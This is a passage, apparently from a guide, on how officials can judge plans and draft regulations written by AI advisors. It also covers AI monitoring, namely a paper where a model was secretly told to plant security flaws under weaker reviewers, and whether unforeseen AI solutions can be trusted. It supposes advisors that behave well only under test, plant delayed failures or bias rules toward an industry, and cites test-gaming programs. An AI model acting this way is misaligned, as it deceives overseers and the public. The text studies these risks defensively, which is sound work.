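Other harms appear only when everyone adopts a proposal. If the new charges lead ten farms to drill private wells, the water table may hardly move, but the wells may run dry if a thousand farms do so. A trial in one town can also look better than the full scheme would, because a factory can avoid the charges by shifting production to a plant in the next town. The first town's water use would then fall, but this saving would disappear once both towns paid the same price. Adding more households in the first town would make the trial's estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

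A trial is also no help if the region couldn't withstand one bad result. Pumping too much water from some aquifers compacts the ground and permanently reduces how much water they can store. The authority can't safely test a pumping rate for this effect on its only aquifer. It could use a computer model or study a region where the damage has already happened, but then it again depends on somebody's judgement of how closely the model or the other region matches its own aquifer.

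An advisor that behaves well only under test can distort some trials more than others. It has little opportunity to do so when the proposal is a pill or a printed price list, because it can't change either one once it has been made. But if the advisor will operate the pumps every day, the trial is testing the advisor's own behaviour, and a year of good decisions may not continue after the trial ends. The official can reduce this risk by testing a fixed schedule that the advisor writes and her staff carry out. A dishonest advisor could still write a schedule that works for a year and fails in the third summer, so she should look closely at anything in it that changes after the trial is over.

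### Adopting in stages

The authority can expand the plan gradually and stop if something goes wrong, rather than choosing between a small trial and the full plan. The rule of three suggests how fast to expand. After n valves without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is at that bound, another n valves would produce about three failures on average. The authority can therefore double the total number of valves at each stage and expect no more than about three households to lose their water during that stage. Starting from 300 valves, ten doublings would cover about 307,000 households.

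This only works if failures appear before the next stage begins. If a fault takes two years to develop and the authority doubles the number of valves every year, most of the region will have the faulty valve before anyone finds out.

Someone also has to be willing to stop the scheme. By the fourth stage, the authority will have paid for the valves, and the officials who chose them will have reasons to explain away bad results. Independent committees reviewed the data in the ziritaxestat and bexotegrast trials, so the companies behind the drugs did not have to be the first to admit that something was wrong. The council could do the same by writing down before each stage which results would end the scheme, and letting people who had no part in choosing the scheme decide whether to stop it. Governments use pilots and sunset clauses for similar reasons.

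The official should also start with the steps that are easy to undo, provided that she can learn something from them about the others. The council can cancel a price rise within a month, but a farmer who has cut down an orchard to plant a new crop can't get it back for years. She also needs to keep the old arrangements working. If the council dismisses the old pumping crew in the first year, it can't go back to those arrangements, even if the plan was meant to be reversible.

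#### What waiting is worth

Waiting has a cost, because a good plan helps nobody until someone adopts it. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much the official expects to learn. Suppose a good plan would save the region £100 million, a bad one would cost it £300 million, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that this one is bad. Adopting it now is worth, on average,

0.8 × £100 million − 0.2 × £300 million = £20 million.

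Suppose a year's trial would cost £15 million in lost savings if the plan is good. If the trial always revealed a bad plan and never rejected a good one, the authority would gain £85 million with 80% probability and lose nothing otherwise, an average gain of £68 million. If the trial caught only half of bad plans, the average would fall to £38 million, which is still better than adopting now. Adopting now would be better only if the trial caught fewer than 20% of bad plans.

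If nobody learned anything during the year, the average would be £8 million, less than she would get by adopting the plan at once, so delay for its own sake is a mistake in this example. Before asking the council to postpone the vote, she should be able to say what result would change her mind and why she expects to see it by the new date.

### A rule that becomes more cautious after failures

Some parts of the plan repeat the same kind of decision, such as how much water to release each week. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a mathematical rule for such decisions, in which a strong AI system proposes actions and weaker reviewers restrain it. The reviewers might be smaller AI models, people or simple safety checks. A safe fallback, such as the usual weekly release, must always be available.

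The advisor gives each possible action a a score, U(a). Each reviewer scores the actions too, and the penalty for an action, Δ(a), is the total amount by which the reviewers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The rule then picks the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Δ(a),

where λ is the current level of caution. The reviewers don't have to know which action is best. They only have to notice when one looks unlike the safe option. Here is an example with invented scores:

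| This week's release | Advisor's score | Penalty | Result if λ = 0.5 | Result if λ = 1.5 | Result if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 4 | **8** | 4 | −2 |
| Small | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | **5.5** | 4 |
| Usual (the fallback) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

After each decision, someone records a loss ℓ, which is 0 if all went well and 1 if something went wrong. The rule then changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the failure rate the authority will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so caution keeps rising while more than one decision in 20 goes wrong.

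Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ* is a level at which the rule always chooses the fallback. In the example, suppose λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 3. The bound is then 16% after 100 decisions and about 6% after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, because enough failures will always push the rule back to the fallback. This requires that the fallback never causes a loss and that the reviewers can distinguish every other action from it at least slightly.

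They tested the rule on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the solutions, and the least thorough solution served as the fallback.

| How the solution was chosen | Contained a planted flaw | Solved the problem |
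|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| The rule, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| The rule, with a 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rule kept the failure rate close to the target, but with a 5% target, the authority in this position would get only a small part of the stronger system's benefit. Less of the benefit was lost in text-based adventure games, where the rule had to limit unethical actions. With a 15% target, the restrained system scored about as well as an unrestrained one and kept violations to 12.7%, compared with 21.5%.

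In the software test, the rule received a report after every choice on whether the solution contained a planted flaw. The official would rarely learn so quickly or so reliably whether a decision had been a mistake. The proof covers limited delays and some random error in the reports, but not harm that nobody ever notices.

Overman and Bayati also say that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes cautious only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable for weekly water releases, where a mistake leaves a few gardens dry, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to drain a reservoir, which the authority would do only once.

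### Ten studies with one assumption in common

When the official can't run a trial, she may have to combine many kinds of indirect evidence. Suppose the plan relies on pumping from the aquifer, and she initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the pumping is unsafe. The advisor gives her ten studies that all conclude it is safe. Each study had a 90% chance of reaching that conclusion if the pumping is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't, so each favours "safe" by 3 to 1.

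If the studies are independent, she can divide the odds that the pumping is unsafe by 3 for each one. The odds start at 1 to 4. Ten studies divide them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves odds of 1 to 236,196. The risk is then about 4 in a million.

Now suppose all ten studies take the same figure for how fast rain refills the aquifer, and there is a 10% chance that this figure is badly wrong. If it is, all ten studies will conclude that the pumping is safe, whatever the truth. To see what this does to the risk, imagine 10,000 plans like this one, of which 8,000 are safe and 2,000 unsafe:

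| | Safe plans | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared figure wrong, so all ten studies are favourable | 800 | 200 |
| Shared figure right, and all ten studies are favourable | 2,510 | about 0 |
| Total with ten favourable studies | 3,310 | 200 |

Of the 3,510 plans with ten favourable studies, 200 (5.7%) are unsafe. This risk is more than 10,000 times the first estimate, although the figures for the individual studies have not changed. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared figure.

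More favourable studies of the same kind would increase the estimated risk. Even a good study of a safe plan has a 10% chance of an unfavourable result, so a long run of only favourable results suggests that the shared figure is wrong. After 20 favourable studies out of 20, the risk would be 10.7%, and after 100 out of 100 it would be back to almost 20%. By then the official could be nearly certain that the figure was wrong and that she had learned nothing from the studies. One favourable study that measured the aquifer in another way, and was as accurate as the others, would instead reduce the risk from 5.7% to about 2%.

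The hard part is finding out what the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues, who had safety assessments of new AI systems in mind, point out that results can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. They mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which conclusions depend on which assumptions, as one way to track these dependencies. Another option is to rely on a few key studies, whose connections are easier to see. But if the advisor picks the studies, the official has to trust its choice.

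She can at least ask her staff to list the data, methods and assumptions behind each study, and then work out, for each item, how many studies would still be valid if it were wrong. If none would be valid with a wrong refill figure, the ten studies give her only one piece of evidence about the aquifer.

### Weighing the two mistakes against the fallback

To decide, the official needs three quantities. One is p, the chance that the plan is bad. The others are the costs of the two mistakes she could make, both measured against the best thing the authority could do without the plan. Let L be the cost of a false acceptance, meaning how much worse off the region would be with a bad plan than with the fallback. Let G be the cost of rejecting a good plan, meaning how much better than the fallback it would have been. Adopting the plan has a higher average value than the fallback if (1 − p)G is greater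 than pL, which is the same as

p < G/(G + L).

With the earlier figures, G is £100 million and L is £300 million, so she should prefer the plan to the fallback if the chance that it is bad is below 25%. She estimated that chance at 20%, so the plan is better than the fallback, though the trial was better still.

The fallback affects both costs. Suppose her engineers improve the authority's old drought plan by £60 million. A good new plan is now worth only £40 million more than the fallback, and a bad one is £360 million worse. The threshold falls to 10%, and she should reject the advisor's plan even though the plan itself hasn't changed. If the drought has already made the old plan unworkable, the threshold rises instead. An hour spent on the fallback may therefore be worth more than another hour on the groundwater chapter.

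Reversibility affects only the cost of a false acceptance. If the authority could detect a bad plan after a year and abandon it with a loss of £50 million instead of £300 million, the threshold would rise from 25% to 67%. An evaluator can therefore reasonably try a proposal that she doubts will work, as long as she can stop it.

At the other extreme, if accepting a bad plan would do 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the evaluator should accept only if the probability that the plan is bad is below about 0.1%. Ten favourable studies would easily bring the probability below that threshold if they were independent, but with a 10% chance of a shared mistake, it remains nearly 60 times too high.

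The official will rarely know p precisely, but she can work out the threshold first and then ask whether her evidence puts the risk clearly on one side of it. If it doesn't, a trial is worth considering, and its value depends on the chance that it would change her decision. She should also be wary of relying on average outcomes when a loss would be permanent. A company that makes a thousand small bets can expect its gains to cover its losses, but a region that loses its only aquifer can't make up for it with later gains. The council may reasonably refuse that risk even at odds it would accept if only money were at stake.

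She can judge the parts of the four hundred pages separately. On Friday she could recommend the new prices in one town, since the council can cancel them, and ask the engineers to test a few hundred valves. She could hold back the extra pumping until someone has measured the aquifer by another method. The reservoir repairs are harder to decide on, because emptying a reservoir during a drought is difficult to undo, but so is a dam failure. If the engineers think the dam can safely wait a year, she has time to check the repair schedule. If they don't, she can't treat waiting as safe, and she has to compare the advisor's schedule with the best one her own staff can produce.

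## Assessing a regulation drafted by an AI system

Government agencies already use AI systems to draft regulations. A regulation gets more scrutiny than most advice. In the United States, an agency has to publish its reasons, members of the public can object, and people harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down. Lawmakers and judges designed these checks for human authors, and some of them work less well when an AI system writes the draft.

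### What agencies have tried

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff in December 2025, one attendee recalled, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a rule it intends to make. One staff member remembered that it seemed to lack the text of the rule.

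The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes of that. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

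"Good enough" can be a sensible standard, since nobody can show that a rule is the best possible one. But somebody has to be able to tell whether a draft meets it, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. If a careful review takes a small team two weeks, the team can review about 25 drafts a year. At 20 minutes each, Gemini could write that many in a little over eight hours. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that the staff's capacity to review should limit how much AI text an agency produces.

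*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the department was also using AI agents to sort public comments by category and detect whether their tone was favourable, a use included in its published AI plans.

Other agencies have gone further in letting AI recommend decisions. In Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem describe SweetREX, a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. The Trump administration set up DOGE to cut spending and regulation. Staff who disagreed with one of the tool's recommendations had to justify themselves in writing. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, and experiments have found that people already defer too readily to an AI system that is wrong.

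In Britain, the government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and experts check its work. The cost of such a tool includes paying for those experts' time as well as running the software. Ascher thinks agencies shouldn't use AI for a task if checking the result takes about as much effort as doing the task, and he isn't sure whether this rules out summarising comments. He suggests trying a tool on past consultations and comparing its summaries with the agency's own, or checking whether it picks up comments that staff have independently judged important. The second method is useful because a random sample could easily miss the few comments that matter most.

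People outside government can use AI to check laws too. An AI tool built by a member of the public flagged an error in Estonia's gambling-tax legislation. A lawyer can usually confirm such an error by reading the text.

### What the existing checks test

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure for federal rules. An agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, and then issues a final rule with a justification that answers the significant comments. If someone sues, a court can consider whether the rule is constitutional, whether a statute authorises it, and whether it is "arbitrary and capricious". Ascher's *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) explains the last test as whether the rule is "reasonable and reasonably explained".

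| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The agency publishes its reasons | Only the explanation, until someone examines it |
| The public comments | The substance, if a commenter knows something relevant |
| A court reviews legal authority | The substance of the legal question |
| A court reviews whether the rule is arbitrary and capricious | Mainly the explanation, including errors of fact or logic in it |

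Courts now review agencies' legal authority more strictly. For 40 years, courts deferred to an agency's interpretation of the statutes it administered, but the Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, as Revesz (2025) explains in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*. A persuasive interpretation from an AI system therefore does little to protect a regulation if the judge reads the statute differently.

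Arbitrary-and-capricious review is harder to classify. Judges look closely for mistakes and may strike down a rule because the agency misread a study or ignored an objection, but they don't redo the study. They are also reluctant to investigate what officials were thinking, so they examine the agency's decision-making process. Goodwin and Salem point out that an agency may not rely on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider. If an AI system relied on such a factor, the agency might never know.

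As with the drought plan, a long, careful explanation is weaker evidence that a rule is good if an AI system could have written one equally well for a bad rule. An agency can still check the explanation's factual claims, and has good reason to do so before publication. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* strongly supports using AI to find outdated rules, but warns that agencies usually can't repair their reasoning afterwards, and that a court might reject a rule over a minor error.

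An agency can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. DOGE used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants related to diversity, then adopted the results as grounds for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026, a federal court held that ChatGPT's classifications were the government's own, according to Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026). The case concerned grants and constitutional rights, so it doesn't settle how courts will treat a regulation drafted by AI.

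#### Nobody has to say that AI wrote it

Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* notes that the public learned how DOGE had screened the grants only because of the lawsuit. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks regulations have the same problem. A litigant can't challenge a rule over an agency's improper use of AI without knowing that the agency used it. But Dooling argues in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and that readers may not recognise the text as AI-written. The presumption of regularity, which is the courts' habit of assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless somebody shows otherwise, makes the secrecy harder to overcome.

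People who comment on a proposed regulation can ask the agency how it used AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher lists questions that his organisation put to one agency, including which AI product the agency used, what prompts staff gave it, what it produced, and how staff checked the results. Agencies already have to disclose the main facts behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions in any computer model they use. Ascher accepts that these duties may not cover every use of AI, but thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that argues for disclosure.

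Knowing who wrote a rule matters more for some checks than for others. Authorship doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is correct, but a reader who trusts a chapter on track wear because an experienced engineer seems to have written it needs to know if that isn't true.

### More accountable, or better at justification?

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has argued that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. The economist James Broughel objects in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that this assumes an agency's published reasons are the ones it acted on. If officials settle a question before the analysis begins, AI will help them write a better justification for the same decision. He thinks agencies will improve only if their incentives change.

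Broughel also expects AI to weaken public comment. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write rules, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Writing a good comment used to take expertise and money, so detail was a sign that the author had something at stake and knew the subject. AI makes detailed comments easy to produce. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge have less reason to write. Fake comments were already a problem before modern chatbots. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

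Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could also use advanced AI to oversee agencies directly, which might give agencies the right incentives. He agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary.

The Estonian case gives Caputo some support, because someone outside government used AI to find a mistake that officials had missed. But that mistake was in a public text. An outsider's AI system could also check whether a study supports the claim an agency cites it for. It couldn't easily find out whether the agency would have dropped the rule if the study had found the opposite, which is Broughel's concern. An agency could reassure him by announcing, before the analysis, which results would make it abandon the proposal.

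Comments that take little effort to write are a smaller problem for an agency that judges them by what it can check. In 2026, the department proposed new lighting rules for driverless vehicles. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a comment from Maxim Vovenko, who warned that other drivers might cut in front of such a vehicle if they knew it would always give way. An agency can test whether drivers do this on the road without knowing anything about Vovenko.

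### A rule for trains carrying toxic chemicals

Suppose an AI advisor drafts a rule lowering the speed limit for trains carrying toxic chemicals from 50 to 40 miles an hour. The advisor predicts that derailments of these trains will fall from 30 a year to 18. It values each of the 12 avoided derailments at $10 million, for a benefit of $120 million a year. Slower journeys would cost $90 million a year, so the rule appears to have a net benefit of $30 million a year.

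The evaluator is the regulator who has to sign the rule. She can sort the draft's claims by how someone could check them, as the water official did:

| Part | The advisor's claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The statute lets the agency set speed limits by cargo. | A lawyer reads the clause and looks for the strongest case against this reading. |
| Cited facts | These trains have 30 derailments a year, and the new limit would add 60,000 hours of running time at $1,500 an hour. | Staff go back to the accident reports, timetables and railway accounts. |
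| Arithmetic | The benefits exceed the costs by $30 million. | Staff redo the sums. |
| Predicted behaviour | The rule will prevent 12 derailments a year. | Staff study earlier speed changes, read the comments and run a pilot. |
| Value judgements | Preventing a derailment is worth $10 million. | Officials who answer to the public decide, after seeing how other values would change the result. |

How easily a lawyer can check the advisor's legal claim depends on how the advisor words it. In Ascher's example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits the holding of one case, but would struggle to verify that it fits every relevant precedent. The regulator could ask the advisor for the three cases that most threaten the rule, and ask an AI critic for any the advisor left out. Her lawyer can read those cases, although the advisor and the critic might both have missed one.

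Checking the facts means finding out what each number includes, as well as whether it was copied correctly. Suppose the accident reports confirm the 30 derailments but show that 10 happened in rail yards, where trains were already moving at walking pace. The new limit can't prevent those 10, so to prevent 12 derailments it would have to cut the other 20 by 60%, rather than the 40% the draft implies.

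The $10 million includes clean-up costs and a dollar value for deaths, injuries and evacuated towns. Experts can report what earlier accidents cost, but they have no special authority to decide what a life is worth. If the prediction of 12 is right, the rule's benefits exceed its cost as long as preventing a derailment is worth more than $7.5 million. Officials who can't agree on an exact value may still agree that it is higher than that.

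#### Is the effect larger than nine?

The prediction that the rule would prevent 12 derailments a year is the hardest figure to check, but the regulator doesn't have to confirm it. Nine avoided derailments at $10 million each would cover the $90 million cost, so once she has checked the other figures, she only has to judge whether the rule would prevent more than nine a year. The rule would still break even if the advisor had overestimated the effect by a third.

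Suppose earlier speed reductions on three similar groups of lines cut derailments by 20%, 35% and 45%. The average is about 33%, which would prevent 10 of the 30 derailments. On that evidence, the rule is probably worth having, but its expected net benefit is $10 million a year rather than $30 million. She should compare the break-even figure of nine derailments with her average estimate rather than the most hopeful one, because preventing only six would lose $30 million, as much as preventing 12 would gain.

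The break-even point moves if the other figures are wrong:

| Annual cost of the rule | If preventing a derailment is worth $10 million | If it is worth $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 9 | 11.25 |
| $120 million | 12 | 15 |

The break-even number can also fall. A train at 40 miles an hour has 36% less kinetic energy than the same train at 50, so the derailments that still happen might do less damage. If each of them cost $1 million less, the rule would break even at just under seven. The advisor's calculation left this out, and the regulator might never have noticed if she had checked only the claims in the draft.

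#### Looking for ways round the rule

If the draft applied only to trains with 20 or more cars of toxic chemicals, a railway with 30 such cars could run two trains of 15 at the old speed limit. The rule would then put more trains on the track without slowing any of them. As with the water charges, the regulator could ask AI critics and people who know the industry, such as retired railway managers, to look for loopholes. She could close this loophole by covering any train with a loaded chemical car. That would slow more trains, so her staff would have to recalculate the cost.

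Companies can also avoid the rule legally, without exploiting its wording. If rail becomes slower, chemical companies may ship more by truck. Suppose this causes road accidents costing $35 million a year. That is equivalent to 3.5 derailments, so the break-even point rises from 9 to 12.5, and the rule fails even if the advisor's prediction about trains is exactly right. Railway records would show only the drop in derailments. Public comment could help, because a trucking firm or a chemical company may know what shippers are likely to do.

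#### A pilot and an expiry date

The regulator could try the lower limit on some lines first. Suppose she divides the lines at random into two halves, each of which would normally have 15 derailments a year. If the advisor is right, the slower half will average nine. But derailments are rare enough for chance to hide the difference. In any one year, there is about a 13% chance that the slower half will have at least as many as the other.

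She would need about five years for an 80% chance of detecting any effect. She would need roughly 80 years to distinguish, with the same reliability, a rule that prevents 12 derailments nationally from one that prevents nine. She therefore can't use a pilot to determine whether the rule passes the break-even point. But she can use it to learn within months how long the delays are, whether railways are splitting their trains, and whether chemicals are moving to the roads. These factors are the most likely to make the calculation wrong, and she can measure them every day.

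A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the agency renews it. Suppose the regulator adopts the rule everywhere for five years. If nothing else changes, there would be about 150 derailments without it, 105 if it only breaks even, and 90 if the advisor is right. A rule that only broke even would produce a count of 90 or fewer about 8% of the time. The national count gives her far more data than the pilot, but she would have no lines without the speed limit to compare with. If railways also replaced their worst track during those years, she might credit the speed limit with improvement that the new track caused.

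The clause is useful only if renewal is a real decision. An AI system could write a convincing case for renewal in minutes, whatever the data showed. The regulator should therefore set the test in advance and let outsiders apply it, as with the staged installation of valves. For example, the rule could lapse if there are more than 105 derailments, adjusted by a stated formula for changes in traffic.

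### What would still get through

The break-even test compares the rule only with doing nothing. Suppose that replacing worn rails on the busiest lines would cost $60 million a year and prevent 15 derailments a year. At $10 million per derailment, the net benefit would be $90 million a year, three times that of the speed limit. The advisor answered a question about speed, and every check could confirm its answer without identifying this better option. Asking for alternatives would help only if the advisor, the staff or a commenter thought of replacing the rails.

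All the checks can also miss errors in the records. If railways don't report some derailments, the advisor's forecast, the staff's recount and the test for renewal will all rely on the same incomplete data. The checks can miss unrecorded harms too, such as a small leak that contaminates a well many years later.

The hardest fault to find may be a bias that shows only across many rules. Reasonable people could value a prevented derailment at anything from $8 million to $12 million, and many other figures in a regulation leave similar room for choice. An advisor that drafted a hundred rules could choose the end of each range that favoured one industry, because of its training or a hidden aim. Every choice would be defensible, and each rule could survive public comment and a lawsuit. To notice the pattern, someone would have to know which rules the advisor had drafted and then compare them.

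## Whether counting on unforeseen solutions is a safety strategy

The regulator could at least read the draft rule and look for its faults, but some plans for AI safety depend on proposals that nobody has written yet. Researchers don't know how to ensure that an AI system far more capable than people would do what people intend, but developers are building more capable systems. One argument for proceeding without an answer is that the systems themselves will find ways to make AI safe that people haven't thought of.

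There is good reason to expect such discoveries. AI systems have already found solutions that experts missed. They work faster than people, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas only a small number of people do alignment research. It can also be sensible to start work without knowing the answer, as governments do when they fund cancer research. But the fact that somebody will probably discover a good drug doesn't justify giving patients an untested one.

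### Surprises that worked and surprises that didn't

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where it estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators thought this was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move.

Two games later, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo played several more strange moves. These were mistakes, and it lost. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's strange moves would have been wrong about these. The result of a game is a better guide to a move's quality than how the move looks, because a Go player's only aim is to win. One game is still weak evidence about one move, since AlphaGo might have won in spite of it. Playing many games from the same position, with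 and without the move, would give much better evidence.

In 2025, DeepMind announced that another system, AlphaEvolve, had found a new way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary search in which language models propose programs and software scores them. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven for 2-by-2 grids, and applying it recursively to 4-by-4 grids takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48. Anyone can check it by expanding the algebra and comparing each of the 16 results with the definition of the product. If they all match, the method works for every pair of grids, so the checker doesn't need to understand how AlphaEvolve found it.

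Searches like this have also produced surprises that were useless. In digital evolution, software makes altered copies of programs and keeps the ones that score best on some test. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of researchers' stories about such experiments. In one, the goal was to repair a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether the list it returned was in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order.

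In another experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The programs in the main environment sped up anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He then varied the inputs to match the main environment, but programs evolved to use their faster routine only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds in the main environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

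These programs passed the test without any plan to deceive. The search kept whatever passed, and the test didn't measure what Ofria cared about. The empty list was as unexpected as move 37, so we can't judge whether a solution is good by how unexpected it is. Expanding the algebra covers every case in which AlphaEvolve's method could fail, but checking that a list is in order covers only part of what sorting requires.

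Researchers can judge the safety of a very capable AI system only by indirect measures such as honesty tests, and a surprising solution might produce good results on those measures without making the system safe.

### Searching until a proposal passes

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for ways to make its next model safe, and one proposal in ten is good. Reviewers accept 90% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones, and the developer adopts the first proposal they accept. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewers would accept 90 of the 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones. The adopted proposal therefore has a one in three chance (45 in 135) of being bad.

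Searching for longer doesn't help. Every new proposal has the same chances as the one before it, so the first to pass has a one-in-three chance of being bad whether it is the second or the two-hundredth.

In general, let g be the share of proposals that are good, a the share of good ones that reviewers accept, and b the share of bad ones that they accept. The chance that the adopted proposal is bad is

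(1 − g)b / (ga + (1 − g)b).

| Good proposals (g) | Good ones accepted (a) | Bad ones accepted (b) | Chance that the adopted one is bad | Average number reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 5% | 33% | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 0.25% | 5% | 21 |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 85% | 170 |
| None | – | 5% | 100% | 20 |

Cutting the false acceptance rate, b, from 5% to 0.5% reduces the risk from 33% to about 5%. Raising the share of good proposals, g, from one in ten to one in two has about the same effect, so optimists are right that a more capable system could make the search safer. But the developer can estimate b by planting bad proposals and counting how many the reviewers accept, and has no comparable way to measure g for a problem that nobody has solved.

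Reviewers can be strict if proposals are easy to produce. In the table's third row, they accept half as many good proposals and half as many bad ones as in the second row. The search takes twice as long, but the result is just as reliable.

If there are no good proposals, the search still ends when the reviewers accept a bad one. A long search can be a warning, because many rejections suggest that there are no good proposals to find. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that one proposal in ten is good or that none are, and the reviewers have a 5% chance of accepting a bad proposal (b). If they accept the first proposal, there is a 51% chance that it is bad. If they reject 20 and accept the twenty-first, the chance is about 80%.

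These figures also assume that nobody trains the system on the reviewers' decisions. Such training could make its bad proposals more convincing. If one in ten proposals were still good but the reviewers began to accept 20% of the bad ones, two thirds of the adopted proposals would be bad.

A developer who wants to rely on such a search therefore has to meet four conditions:

- **A test that rejects bad solutions.** The rate of false acceptance has to be small compared with the share of proposals that are good.
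- **A safe way to run the search.** The calculation treats a rejected proposal as harmless, but a capable system might do damage while it worked on the problem or while somebody tested its ideas.
- **Enough time.** Reviewing 11 proposals one after another, at three months each, would take almost three years.
- **A fallback if nothing passes.** The developer needs something acceptable to do instead, such as not building the next model.

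### Building a safe researcher first

In 2022, Leike proposed a more modest goal than solving the whole alignment problem, which was to first build an AI system good enough at alignment research, and safe enough, to help people align its more capable successors. Carlsmith calls such a system an alignment MVP, after the "minimum viable product" that a company builds before the full version. He defines it as a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

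OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in 2023. It formed a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, after both leaders had left.

Carlsmith argues that this indirect route is feasible whenever the direct one is. If people could work out by themselves how to build a safe superintelligence, they could also build a safe system with only expert-level ability, which should be no harder. That system could then help them build the safe superintelligence. The indirect route might even be feasible when the direct one isn't. This comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't show that either route is feasible.

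A system that can do alignment research can probably also help developers build more capable AI. If it speeds up that work more than it speeds up safety research, people will have less time to finish the safety research.

Carlsmith would start with research that people can check by experiment. He expects AI systems to become good at it sooner, since people can tell when the systems have succeeded. People could then use those systems to run many experiments on evaluation itself. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce those results. They could also build a simulated society, ask for forecasts about it, and run the simulation forward to see which forecasts came true.

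In this way, Carlsmith hopes to improve the test before anyone has to rely on it for questions that only argument can settle. A method that works on string theory may still fail on those questions. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the alignment MVP without major conceptual breakthroughs, but thinks a safe superintelligence will probably require more conceptual research.

He thinks slowing the development of more capable systems would remain extremely important even if AI systems were doing good alignment research, because rushing that research would be dangerous. Expert-level research might also never be enough. In that case, automated research could still help by producing evidence of the danger in time for people to act on it.

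### Can people delegate work they couldn't do?

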